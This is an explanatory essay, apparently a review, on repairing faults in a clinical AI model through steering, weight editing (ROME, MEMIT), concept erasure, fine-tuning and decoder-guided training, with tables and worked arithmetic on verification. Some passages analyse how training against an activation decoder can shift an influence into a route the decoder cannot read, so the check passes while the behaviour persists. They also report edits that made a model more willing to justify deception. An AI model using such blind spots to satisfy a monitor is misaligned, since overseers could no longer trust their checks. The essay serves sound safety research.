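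Few users would notice which operation a tool performs. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built a tool for scaling features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its slider ran from −1, which switched a feature off, to +1, which doubled it. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers tried the tool, but only one understood what the slider did. Others thought it adjusted weights or fine-tuned the model. It would help a GP more to see how each setting changes the advice for a few typical patients.

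Steering has worked well on some specific faults. Sandoval (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, summarises his team's work on language models that write insecure code. A model could explain the vulnerability it had just written, so it had the relevant knowledge. The team found that information about security was present from the early layers but had no effect until the last one, where output formatting requirements overrode it. Adding a steering vector for each type of vulnerability at that layer reduced insecure code by up to 74%. Sandoval warns that other unsafe behaviours may not be confined to a single layer.

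The diagnosis was useful here because it showed which kind of repair was needed. A model that has learned nothing about a vulnerability needs training, but one that doesn't use what it has learned may only need steering. Likewise, the GP's model might have learned that fit older patients do well in surgery but not use this when it makes a recommendation.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the GP's problem. The researchers had OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. They then replaced one activation, at the position of the disease's name in layer 18, with a pattern taken from male patients. In one example with multiple sclerosis, this changed the described patient from a 42-year-old woman to a 45-year-old man. The replacement did not work at its normal strength,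 but at double strength or more it made every patient male, for both multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

This shows that a change in one place can control the patient's gender. It is weaker evidence that the model normally determines the gender there, because the normal pattern was not enough to change the gender. The change also doesn't correct the model's bias. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women, so a model that describes only male patients has a worse bias than one that overstates the difference. To correct the bias, researchers would have to steer the model towards the right proportion of women, which is harder than switching the gender in every case.

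### Rewriting facts and erasing concepts

A weight edit remains in place after the run ends. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, ROME, in 2022 to change single facts. Given a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and a new answer, ROME changes one weight matrix in one layer.

ROME treats that matrix, *W*, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key **k** is the activation that stands for Paris, and the value is what the layer passes on about it. To store a new value **v**\*, ROME adds a correction to the matrix:

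$$W'=W+(\mathbf{v}^*-W\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{u}^{\top},\qquad \mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{k}=1$$

Multiplying *W′* by **k** gives exactly **v**\*, so the new fact replaces the old one. For any other key **k′**, the output shifts by (**v**\* − *W***k**) times the number **u**<sup>⊤</sup>**k′**. The edit barely changes the model's facts about Marseille if this number is close to zero for Marseille's key, but corrupts them if that key is too similar to the key for Paris. ROME therefore chooses **u** using statistics on the keys of many other subjects.

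In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They measured success with a rewrite score, the increase in the probability of the new answer as a share of the largest possible increase. If the probability rises from 1% to 99%, the score is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 99%. ROME's average score at its usual layer was 99%. They also checked whether an edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt and whether it left answers about similar subjects unchanged.

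ROME edits facts about single subjects, so it doesn't suit the GP's request to correct an excessive weight on age. The agent could try to store the "fact" that a 72-year-old should have surgery. At best, this would make surgery the default for every 72-year-old, including frail ones, and change nothing for 73-year-olds.

Barez suggests addressing the link between age and risk with PISCES, a method for erasing a concept from the weights. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), which Barez co-authored, presents PISCES as a way to remove undesirable or sensitive material, such as protected information. The method takes the name of a concept and a set of sparse autoencoder features that represent it well, and uses those features to find what to remove.

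*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compares it with two other erasure methods, RMU and CRISP, on eight concepts, including baseball, gambling and uranium. The table shows how accurately two models answered open-ended questions about a concept after its erasure, so lower is better:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| RMU | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| CRISP | 2.5% | 5.5% |

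All three methods removed nearly all of the knowledge, and none was best on both models. But removing the concept of age this thoroughly would be harmful in the surgery case, because a medical model needs that concept to choose a child's dose or decide who needs screening. Erasing the link between age and risk while keeping both concepts is a different task, and success with baseball and uranium is little evidence that PISCES could do it.

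### Fine-tuning, prompting and AxBench

Fine-tuning needs only examples of the right behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to know where the fault is. For the surgery model, these examples could be pairs of records that differ in age but should get the same recommendation. The agent can limit side effects by freezing most of the network and training only the components identified through localisation, or by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

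*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of these methods. It tested how well each method could make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The tests used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 9 billion. The fine-tuning methods learned each concept from 72 examples.

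A language model judged each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}}+1/s_{\text{instruction}}+1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by filling every answer with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

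The researchers separately tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. That result is an AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns a change to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
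| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the best way to steer overall, but its lead came from the larger model, and on the smaller one it was about level with LoReFT. The figure for fine-tuning all weights covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model. ReFT-r1, which the team developed, was the only method based on added vectors that came close to fine-tuning. With every steering method, the answers followed their instructions less well as the steering got stronger.

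But AxBench measures how well a method adds a topic, whereas the GP wants to reduce an influence. Prompting may be much worse at reducing one. When He and colleagues told language models to ignore a factor, more than half of its influence remained. The ranking in the table may not hold for corrections, but it shows that an agent should never assume a method is better just because it works on the model's internals.

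Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026. Wu and colleagues had used features with automatically generated labels, and they acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the features' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For tags from several of the sites, the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

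The comparison with LoRA gives the features an advantage. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts. LoRA might have improved with the new tags too, but its score comes from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature, whereas the agent has to work with whatever concept the GP complained about. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

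### Turning the answer "No" into a correction

Barez's most original proposal is to correct the model through the activation decoder. The agent gives the decoder a question, such as "Is age driving this recommendation?" If the decoder outputs "Yes" but the GP wants the answer to be "No", the agent can use the difference to train the target model.

Let *θ* be the target model's weights and **h**<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) its activations on the patient's record *x*. The decoder takes these activations and the question *q*, and gives a probability to each answer. The loss is small when "No" is probable:

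$$L(\theta)=-\log p_{\text{decoder}}\big(\text{“No”}\mid q,\ \mathbf{h}_\theta(x)\big)$$

The decoder is itself a neural network, so the agent can calculate how the loss would change with each activation. The activations depend on the target model's weights, and the chain rule connects the two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\left(\frac{\partial\mathbf{h}_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf{h}_\theta},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

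The decoder's weights stay fixed, and the step size *η* sets how far the target model's weights move. The agent needs only a sentence and some patient records, not a label for the right recommendation.

A model with a single weight shows how this works and where it can go wrong. Suppose that for this patient the activation *h* equals the weight *w* on age, and that a higher *h* counts against surgery. Suppose also that the decoder gives "Yes" a probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>). With *w* = 2, the probability of "No" is 12%, and the gradient of the loss is 0.88. One step with *η* = 1 lowers the weight to 1.12 and raises the probability of "No" to 25%.

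The loss doesn't make training stop at the right point. The GP may want the weight on age to fall to 1, but the probability of "No" there is still only 27%. It reaches 50% at a weight of zero, where age has no influence, and further training pushes the weight below zero. At −3 the probability is 95%, and the model would count old age in favour of surgery. A better decoder would also answer "Yes" when age has a negative influence, so training would settle near zero. That would still remove the influence of age instead of reducing it, because a yes-or-no question can't express "half as much".

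The loss also affects only what the decoder can read, so if age influences the recommendation by a second route that the decoder misses, training won't target that route. If the decoder answers "Yes" whenever the record mentions age, training will push the network to discard all information about age. To guard against this, the agent could include records where age should matter, with "Yes" as the target answer, and penalise changes to recommendations that were already right.

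Pan, Chen and Steinhardt used a loss of this kind in the original LatentQA work to make a model less prone to stereotypes and to control the tone of its text. Barez proposes extending it to an expert's objections to particular decisions, but he has not tested this, and it would demand more of the decoder. Karvonen and colleagues point out that researchers had tested earlier decoders only in narrow ways, for instance on user attributes left out of training, and not on tasks very different from those in training. Using a decoder as a loss also adds a difficulty, because training pushes the activations towards whatever makes the decoder output "No". That can include patterns unlike anything in the decoder's training data, where its answers mean little.

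### Choosing between corrections

Barez doesn't expect any one method to be best for every fault. Very local changes can miss a fault that is spread across the network, while broad ones are more likely to have side effects. The agent would therefore compare several candidate corrections by their fix rates and side effects.

Suppose the agent tests three corrections to the surgery model. The figures are invented:

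| Correction | Fix rate | Right recommendations made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the age feature while the model runs | 70% | 3% |
| Fine-tune on pairs of records | 88% | 9% |
| Erase the concept of age | 80% | 15% |

Erasure can be ruled out because fine-tuning fixes more cases and spoils fewer. The remaining two methods form a Pareto front, meaning that neither is better on both measures, so the choice depends on whether fixing more cases matters more than spoiling fewer.

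The better choice depends on how common the fault is. If the model wrongly recommends against surgery for 100 of 1,000 patients, halving the feature corrects 70 of these recommendations and spoils 27 of the other 900, a net gain of 43. Fine-tuning corrects 88 but spoils 81, a net gain of 7. In a clinic for older patients, where the fault might affect 400 of 1,000, the net gain is 298 with fine-tuning and 262 with halving. At these rates, fine-tuning is better once the fault affects more than a quarter of patients.

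This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which a surgeon would probably dispute. An unnecessary operation can kill a patient, while wrongly refusing one may only delay it. Barez's plan to have the GP approve the correction matters because the agent can't work out from the test results how to weigh these harms, but the GP needs to see the numbers for her own patients. A participant in Labarta and colleagues' study asked for something similar, a global score that would show whether a local fix was worth its effects elsewhere.

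Barez also wants to measure side effects on related and unrelated abilities separately. With more measures, fewer corrections are ruled out. For example, erasure is worse than fine-tuning on both measures in the table, but it would return to the Pareto front if it were the only correction that didn't affect the model's unrelated abilities.

The agent also needs fresh cases for the final comparison, because if it tries 20 steering strengths and reports the best result, that result is partly luck. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the strength on half of their instructions and scoring it on the other half. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths and used cross-validation, which repeats such a split several times.

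The candidates should also include an instruction in the prompt, since prompting did best in AxBench. Barez lists ROME and PISCES among the baselines for his system but omits prompting, which is much easier. If a sentence in the prompt fixes as many cases as a permanent edit, with as few side effects, the hospital has to decide whether the edit is worth the trouble.

### Does a successful repair prove the diagnosis?

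Interpretability researchers often can't check their findings, because nobody knows how the network produces its outputs. Barez argues that repairs can provide this check. If a correction based on localisation fixes the problem, he writes, "the localization was correct", and he calls the outcomes of interventions "ground truth" for interpretability.

Hase and colleagues found strong evidence against this inference. They first located facts in GPT-J with causal tracing. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might give "Seattle" a probability of 92%. The researchers add noise to the words "Space Needle", which lowers the probability to almost zero, and then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

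They traced 652 facts this way and edited each with ROME at various layers to test whether edits work best at the layers that carry the fact. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between edit success and the tracing results was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

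One reason is that the edits worked at almost every layer, with an average rewrite score above 96% at all those tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The result is therefore less damaging to causal tracing, which may still correctly show where a fact is stored. But the edits' success at almost every layer is a serious problem for Barez's argument, because an edit that works almost anywhere can't confirm that the agent found the right place.

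The effect on the agent's confidence is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that the diagnosis is right before the repair, *r* the chance that a repair works if the diagnosis is right, and *w* the chance that it works anyway if the diagnosis is wrong. After a successful repair, the probability that the diagnosis is right is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,w}$$

Suppose the agent is 50% confident in its diagnosis before it attempts a repair. If repairs work 99% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 96% of the time when it is wrong, a successful repair raises that confidence to only 50.8%. If repairs based on a wrong diagnosis work only 10% of the time, success raises it to about 91%. The agent can estimate *w*, the success rate of repairs based on a wrong diagnosis, by making equally large changes to parts of the network that its diagnosis ruled out. Without this comparison, it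 is hard to tell how much a successful repair supports the diagnosis.

Hase and colleagues studied facts rather than biases, in a model that is now old. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing did help predict success for the edit they designed to resemble causal tracing most closely, which has to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing the early to middle layers worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results.

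People can also repair a model without diagnosing the fault. In Labarta and colleagues' study, participants had to correct two faults in CLIP. Words written on a picture could override what it showed, and changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman led the model to choose a lower-status job. All eight participants corrected both faults. One fixed the first in four attempts without noticing what was wrong or which feature was responsible. Another strengthened the features for bananas until the model answered "banana", which was the right label but left the influence of the written words in place. Both faults were easy to see, and a fix only had to work on the picture in front of the participant, so the study doesn't show how often such fixes would work on new cases.

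The GP's agent could succeed in the same way, by strengthening whatever favours surgery until the 72-year-old gets his operation. Fine-tuning could also fix the fault on most held-out patients without any claim about where the fault was.

A failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. A probe's direction in the activations reliably indicated the concept, but pushing the model along that direction hardly worked. An agent that blamed the failure on poor localisation would search again for components it had already found.

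In discussing the limits of his plan, Barez makes the weaker claim that an explanation that leads to a successful fix "captured something real". This is easier to defend, although the participant who found a fix by trial and error had no explanation. Two of his proposed tests would provide better evidence than the repair. In models with planted faults, researchers could compare the components that the agent identifies with those known to be responsible. They could also check whether the agent can predict the effects of a change before making it. If the agent correctly predicts that an edit will alter the advice for fit patients over 70 but not for frail ones, its diagnosis is much less likely to be wrong.

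A GP who only wants her patients to get the right advice still has reason to care why a repair works, because she can test it on only a limited range of patients. If the agent reached the repair by trial and error, it has no basis for predicting what the edited model will recommend for a 95-year-old or for an operation that nobody tested. It has some basis if it has correctly found that age acts through the model's estimate of risk.

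## Checking a correction and making it last

The GP's 72-year-old patient now gets his operation, but this is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the agent chose the correction to produce exactly this result. Barez therefore plans a series of checks after every change to the model and uses each failed check to help identify which earlier step went wrong.

### Five checks

Suppose the GP has told the agent that age should count half as much for this operation. The agent could then run these checks:

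| Check | Test in the surgery case | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen cases of the fault | Fit patients over 70 whose records played no part in the repair | The change was too weak, or localisation missed a component |
| Related cases | Patients of 69 and 73, frail patients, other operations | The edit depends on details of one record, or the agent misjudged the scope of the complaint |
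| General ability | Other medical questions and ordinary text | The edited component does more than the agent thought |
| Substitutes for age | Records with a date of birth but no age | Age reaches the decision by another route |
| Explanation and behaviour | A new explanation, then a change to whatever it names | The edit affected the explanation and the decision differently |

In the earlier invented results, the model advised against surgery for 60% of 72-year-olds with few other risk factors and 5% of similar 40-year-olds, a gap of 55 percentage points. If age should count half as much, the gap should fall to roughly 27 points. If it falls only to 45, the agent can strengthen the same change to find out why. The original change was too weak if the gap then keeps shrinking, but if the gap levels off at 40 points, another component probably accounts for the rest. A gap of zero is also a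 failure, because age should still count, but a test that only counted fit 72-year-olds who now get surgery would score it as a complete success.

The correction should carry over to similar cases, such as a patient of 73 or a record that says "aged 72" instead of "72-year-old". It should not change a child's dose, or the advice on operations for which the GP thinks age matters more.

Barez would test general ability with broad benchmarks and perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly. If the model gets worse at reading dates or doses, the component the agent took for an age detector probably responds to numbers in general.

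Checking for substitutes needs more care. The agent can delete the patient's age but leave "born in 1954" or "retired". Some things that go with age, such as a long history of heart disease, matter in their own right, so the agent should compare records that have the same clinical findings and differ only in the substitute, for instance "retired" and "works part-time". If the recommendation still changes, Barez suggests a broader correction. A change closer to the decision might be enough, because it could block several routes from age to the recommendation at the point where they meet.

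Finally, the agent explains a recommendation by the edited model and tests the explanation. If age now plays a small part according to the explanation, but changing the age from 72 to 52 still reverses many recommendations, the explanation is wrong. The decoder learned from the original model's activations and may no longer fit the edited model.

Orgad and colleagues would also compare the correction with prompting and fine-tuning, and test whether the result holds across random seeds. Barez also wants to test the checks themselves, by introducing side effects on purpose to see whether the checks catch them, and by counting how often the checks reject a good correction.

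### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the edited model handles *n* unseen cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 cases, *p* is about 1%. If the model advises 10,000 such patients a year, around 100 could still get the wrong recommendation. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the agent needs about 470 cases instead of 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

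The calculation assumes independent cases, but an agent that invents patients will be tempted to write many versions of a few records. If *m* versions of each record have correlated results, with correlation *ρ*, then *N* cases are worth only about

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Testing ten versions of each of 30 records gives about as much information as testing 55 independent cases, if results for versions of the same record have a correlation of 0.5. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

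A good overall result can also hide a group with hardly any data. If only 12 of the 300 patients are over 85, success with all 12 is compatible with a failure rate of 22% in that age group.

The same arithmetic shows why the agent needs fresh cases after choosing a correction. A correction that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without a failure. But if the agent tries 20 such corrections on separate sets of 300 cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

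### One decoder in two roles

In Barez's hair-colour example, the same activation decoder guides the training and then confirms that hair colour no longer matters. This check is circular because the training aimed for the answer "No".

Suppose the agent is 50% confident that the influence has gone. After this training, the decoder might answer "No" 99% of the time if the influence has gone and 97% of the time if it hasn't. A "No" would then raise the agent's confidence only to 50.5%, by the same calculation as for successful repairs.

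A small example shows how the decoder's answer and the model's behaviour can come apart. Suppose the model stores hair colour in two places, A and B, both of which add to the estimated risk, but the decoder reads only A:

| Result of training | Effect through A | Effect through B | Total effect on risk | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Influence removed from A only | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
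| Influence moved from A to B | 0 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Influence removed completely | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The outcome in the third row could become more likely if the agent penalises any change to recommendations that were already right, which is a sensible way to limit side effects. Moving the influence from A to B leaves every recommendation unchanged and still satisfies the decoder, so both parts of the training objective reward it. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because Barez has not tested the method.

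In the simplest independent test, which doesn't use the decoder, the agent changes "brown hair" to "grey hair" in several hundred records and counts how many recommendations change. A language model can also give different answers to the same record, so the agent needs to run the unchanged records twice for comparison. If 6% of recommendations change with hair colour and 2% change between the two unchanged runs, hair colour probably still has an effect. Barez's agenda already includes a check of this kind, testing corrected models on varied patients, but the hair-colour example doesn't use it.

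Other tests look inside the model. The agent can copy the activations for hair colour from one patient's run into another's and see whether the advice changes. It can also train a new classifier on the edited model's activations, but this only shows whether the model still represents hair colour, not whether the model uses it. A second decoder helps if it learned from different data, because decoders with the same kind of training may miss the same things.

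### Finding side effects nobody listed

Benchmarks measure only what their designers thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for other changes. The method gives the original and edited models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads 20 pairs of responses and describes how the two models differ.

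The descriptions could be wrong, so the team tests each one on new responses from the same group. Another language model receives the description and a single response, with no label showing which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits one model or the other. A description passes if these ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested. A language model then summarises the recurring themes in the descriptions that pass.

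To test the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to answer as a person with a trait such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They ran the test four times for each of 36 traits. In every run, at least one description identified the trait from prompts about other subjects, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. For opposition to LGBTQ rights, only 10% did, probably because the model was reluctant to express this view.

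They then examined three real changes to models. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs:

| Change | Statements on values and personality (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten facts edited with ROME | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

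The second row is the most relevant to expert corrections. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in a language model with 8 billion weights. One edit changed the city where the theatre director Abel Seyler died to Tirana, Albania. The edits worked by the usual measure, with accuracy on the new facts rising from 36% to 98%. A standard test of the model's values and personality, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, showed almost no change.

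In its longer answers, however, the model now often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also seemed more willing to justify harm or deception. The drift towards Albania fits the edited facts, but the ethical change has no obvious link to them. If ten edits to minor facts can have these effects, a hospital can't assume that a correction to a surgery model will only affect surgery.

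The ethical finding needs a more direct test before anyone relies on it. A description can pass because one part of it is accurate, and the researchers did not test the summarised themes separately. The differences were also modest, as the average AUC for the ten edits was between 0.63 and 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. With two other language models as judges, about half as many descriptions passed.

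The choice of prompts matters even more. Removing Harry Potter from the model appeared to have no side effects when the prompts were 135 groups of statements about values, but the model gave vaguer and less accurate answers when it had to complete sentences about people. To audit the surgery model, the agent should therefore use patient records as well as general text. The method is based on typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. Each description costs about 10 cents, so the 200 descriptions for the ten edits cost around $20, which is cheap enough to repeat after every correction.

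### Corrections that fade

A developer will probably keep training the model after the GP's correction, for instance on new guidelines. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that a successful edit, such as one that makes a model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, can be lost when the model is later fine-tuned on unrelated data.

How many edits survive depends on the editing method and the later training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that training all the weights damages many more edits than LoRA does. It also found that edits made with AlphaEdit were easier to lose than those made with MEMIT. AlphaEdit stores new facts where they should interfere least with what the model already knows, and the paper suggests that later training can overwrite this space just as freely. In one test, fine-tuning made some failed edits succeed.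 The hospital should therefore repeat all the checks after every update.

Removing a concept may not be permanent either. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied small language models that identify names of people, places and organisations in text. They disabled the half of each model's neurons that responded most strongly to place names, then retrained the model on its original task.

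In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, disabling neurons that responded strongly to place names cut the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.03. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.92. The concept had partly moved to other layers. The last layer had the largest share of place-name neurons before the removal, but a middle layer did after retraining. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with related concepts take over more easily, but caution that the link is uncertain.

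Retraining rewarded the model for recognising places, so the recovery isn't surprising. A surgery model would be in the same position if its next training data came from hospitals that rarely operate on older patients. The experiment is less convincing for another model, DistilGPT2, because disabling random neurons lowered its performance more than disabling the ones for place names (a fall from 0.44 to 0.22, compared with 0.43 to 0.39). The researchers may not have disabled the most important neurons in that model.

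If the agent monitors only the neurons it edited, it will see that they are still inactive and miss a fault that has returned elsewhere. It has to test the recommendations again.

Barez cites this study but still rates the robustness of his own approach as "High", compared with "Low" for instructions learned in training and "Medium" for training on human feedback. He argues that no prompt can bring back a behaviour once the components behind it are gone. He has not tested the rating, and elsewhere in the agenda he admits that nobody can guarantee a capability has been completely removed, because networks are redundant. His argument also doesn't apply to steering and fine-tuning, which are among his own methods but leave the components in place. Any correction that makes age count half as much must leave them in place too.

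### Thousands of successive edits

Later corrections can also damage earlier ones. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. The model was stable at first, but after the tenth round both the edits and its general abilities collapsed almost entirely. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), the general abilities of models edited with earlier methods fell to nearly zero, typically within 4,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that the oldest edits are particularly likely to fail.

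Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the problem to how the changes add up. MEMIT, like ROME, stores facts in a weight matrix as keys and values. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the total change to the matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects the earlier ones, the total can still grow with the logarithm of that number. It stays below a fixed limit if the result is always the same as if all the edits had been made together, which means choosing the total change Δ that minimises

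$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K-V\|^2+\lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|^2$$

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the original matrix, *K* and *V* hold the keys and new values of all the edits so far, and *K*<sub>0</sub> and *V*<sub>0</sub> hold the knowledge to preserve. The numbers *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the balance between the two aims. Liu and colleagues found a way to update the solution one edit at a time by keeping running totals:

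$$\Delta=BA^{-1},\qquad A=\lambda_1\sum_i\mathbf{k}_i\mathbf{k}_i^{\top}+\lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top},\qquad B=\lambda_1\sum_i(\mathbf{v}_i-W_0\mathbf{k}_i)\mathbf{k}_i^{\top}$$

The guarantee assumes that each edit's key and target stay fixed, and it doesn't fully cover edits spread over several layers that affect each other. The team nevertheless made 10,000 successive edits to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and it did not collapse:

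| Edits | New fact given | New fact given after rephrasing | Unrelated answers preserved | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe performance as high on all the editing measures, but the scores for keeping unrelated answers unchanged are very low. By the paper's definition, an unedited model would score 100%, so most of the damage seems to occur in the first 1,000 edits. On a second set of facts, the score was better but still only 37% to 38%. Half of the new facts also failed to carry over to a rephrased question. In a medical model, these failures would matter more than whether the model survives the editing.

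The general knowledge tests may also be too small to detect a modest loss. All the published scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each test had about 200 questions. The margin of error for a score near 72% would then be about 6 points either way, so the test would reveal a collapse but could easily miss a loss of 3 or 4 points.

Other recent methods also avoid collapse. *Norm Anchors* reports one that kept most general abilities stable over 20,877 edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes another that kept the model's abilities close to the original's. A hospital might make only a few hundred corrections, far fewer than in these studies. But the studies all edited separate facts, whereas the GP's corrections would change how the model weighs evidence, and several might affect the same decision.

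Barez warns that two corrections can combine to create a new fault. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for old age and 2 for frailty, and advises against surgery when the total is 2.5 or more. One doctor halves the points for age, and another halves those for frailty. After either correction alone, a frail 90-year-old still scores 3, and the model advises against surgery. After both, she scores 2, and the model recommends it.

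Checking each correction separately would not reveal this. The agent should add the test cases for every accepted correction to a permanent collection and run the whole collection after each new correction, along with tests of combined cases, such as patients who are both old and frail. Some of these tests will fail by chance. If the tests for each of 200 earlier corrections have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten corrections will be wrongly flagged on an average run.

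### When experts disagree

Two GPs may also order opposite corrections. One wants age to count less for this operation, and the other thinks the original weight was right. The result could depend on the editing method rather than on who is right. ROME replaces the old value with the new one, so the latest correction prevails. With the formula above, if two edits have the same key but different values, the sum of squares is smallest halfway between them, apart from the effect of the knowledge to be preserved. Both doctors would get a compromise that neither asked for, with no sign that they had disagreed.

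The agent should therefore compare each request with earlier ones before it edits anything, and refer conflicts to people. Some conflicts are about facts, such as whether fit 72-year-olds have more complications than fit 60-year-olds. Patient outcomes can help settle these, although a hospital learns how surgery went only for the patients it operated on. Other conflicts are about how much risk is worth taking for a chance to walk without pain. Data can't settle these, and the patient's view should count for more than either doctor's. The best correction may then be to have the model present the options instead of recommending one.

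Agreement among experts can mislead too. Suppose five doctors each judge 80% of corrections correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But suppose they all learned the same outdated rule, which makes them all wrong on 15% of corrections, and only their other mistakes are independent. Each doctor is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 85% of the time, and adding more doctors with the same training can't raise that.

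To guard against this, Barez recommends using a diverse pool of experts and monitoring for systematic drift. Diversity helps only if the experts' mistakes have different causes. Surgeons from different hospitals may still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbook, so adding an anaesthetist or a geriatrician might help more than adding another surgeon.

### A shared record of corrections

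Barez proposes that the system keep its corrections as pairs of questions and answers, such as "Is hair color influencing this decision?" and "No". Experts who work on separate copies of a model could then combine their lists, publish them, and use them to train other models. The pairs can be used with any model that has a suitable decoder, whereas an edit to specific weights is useless in a different model.

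But a question and answer alone leave out most of what the next user needs. Asked "Is age driving this recommendation?", a GP thinking of fit patients might answer "No" and one thinking of frail patients might answer "Yes". A combined list would contain both answers, and training on it would teach the model a contradiction. Each entry should also include the patient's relevant details, the operation, the expert's speciality, the reason for the correction, the test results, and any objections by colleagues. Much of this comes from medical records, so before publication someone would have to remove anything that could identify the patient.

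The record would also help developers undo a mistaken correction. Restoring an earlier copy of the model would undo every later correction as well. With the running totals in Liu and colleagues' formula, developers could in principle subtract one edit's terms and recalculate the matrix, if they had stored that edit's key and value. The paper's experiments only add edits, so removing one would need its own tests.

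### Who may approve a change

In Barez's loop, the GP approves the correction to her own model. When other doctors use the same model, her decision also affects their patients. The agenda leaves open whose expertise should count.

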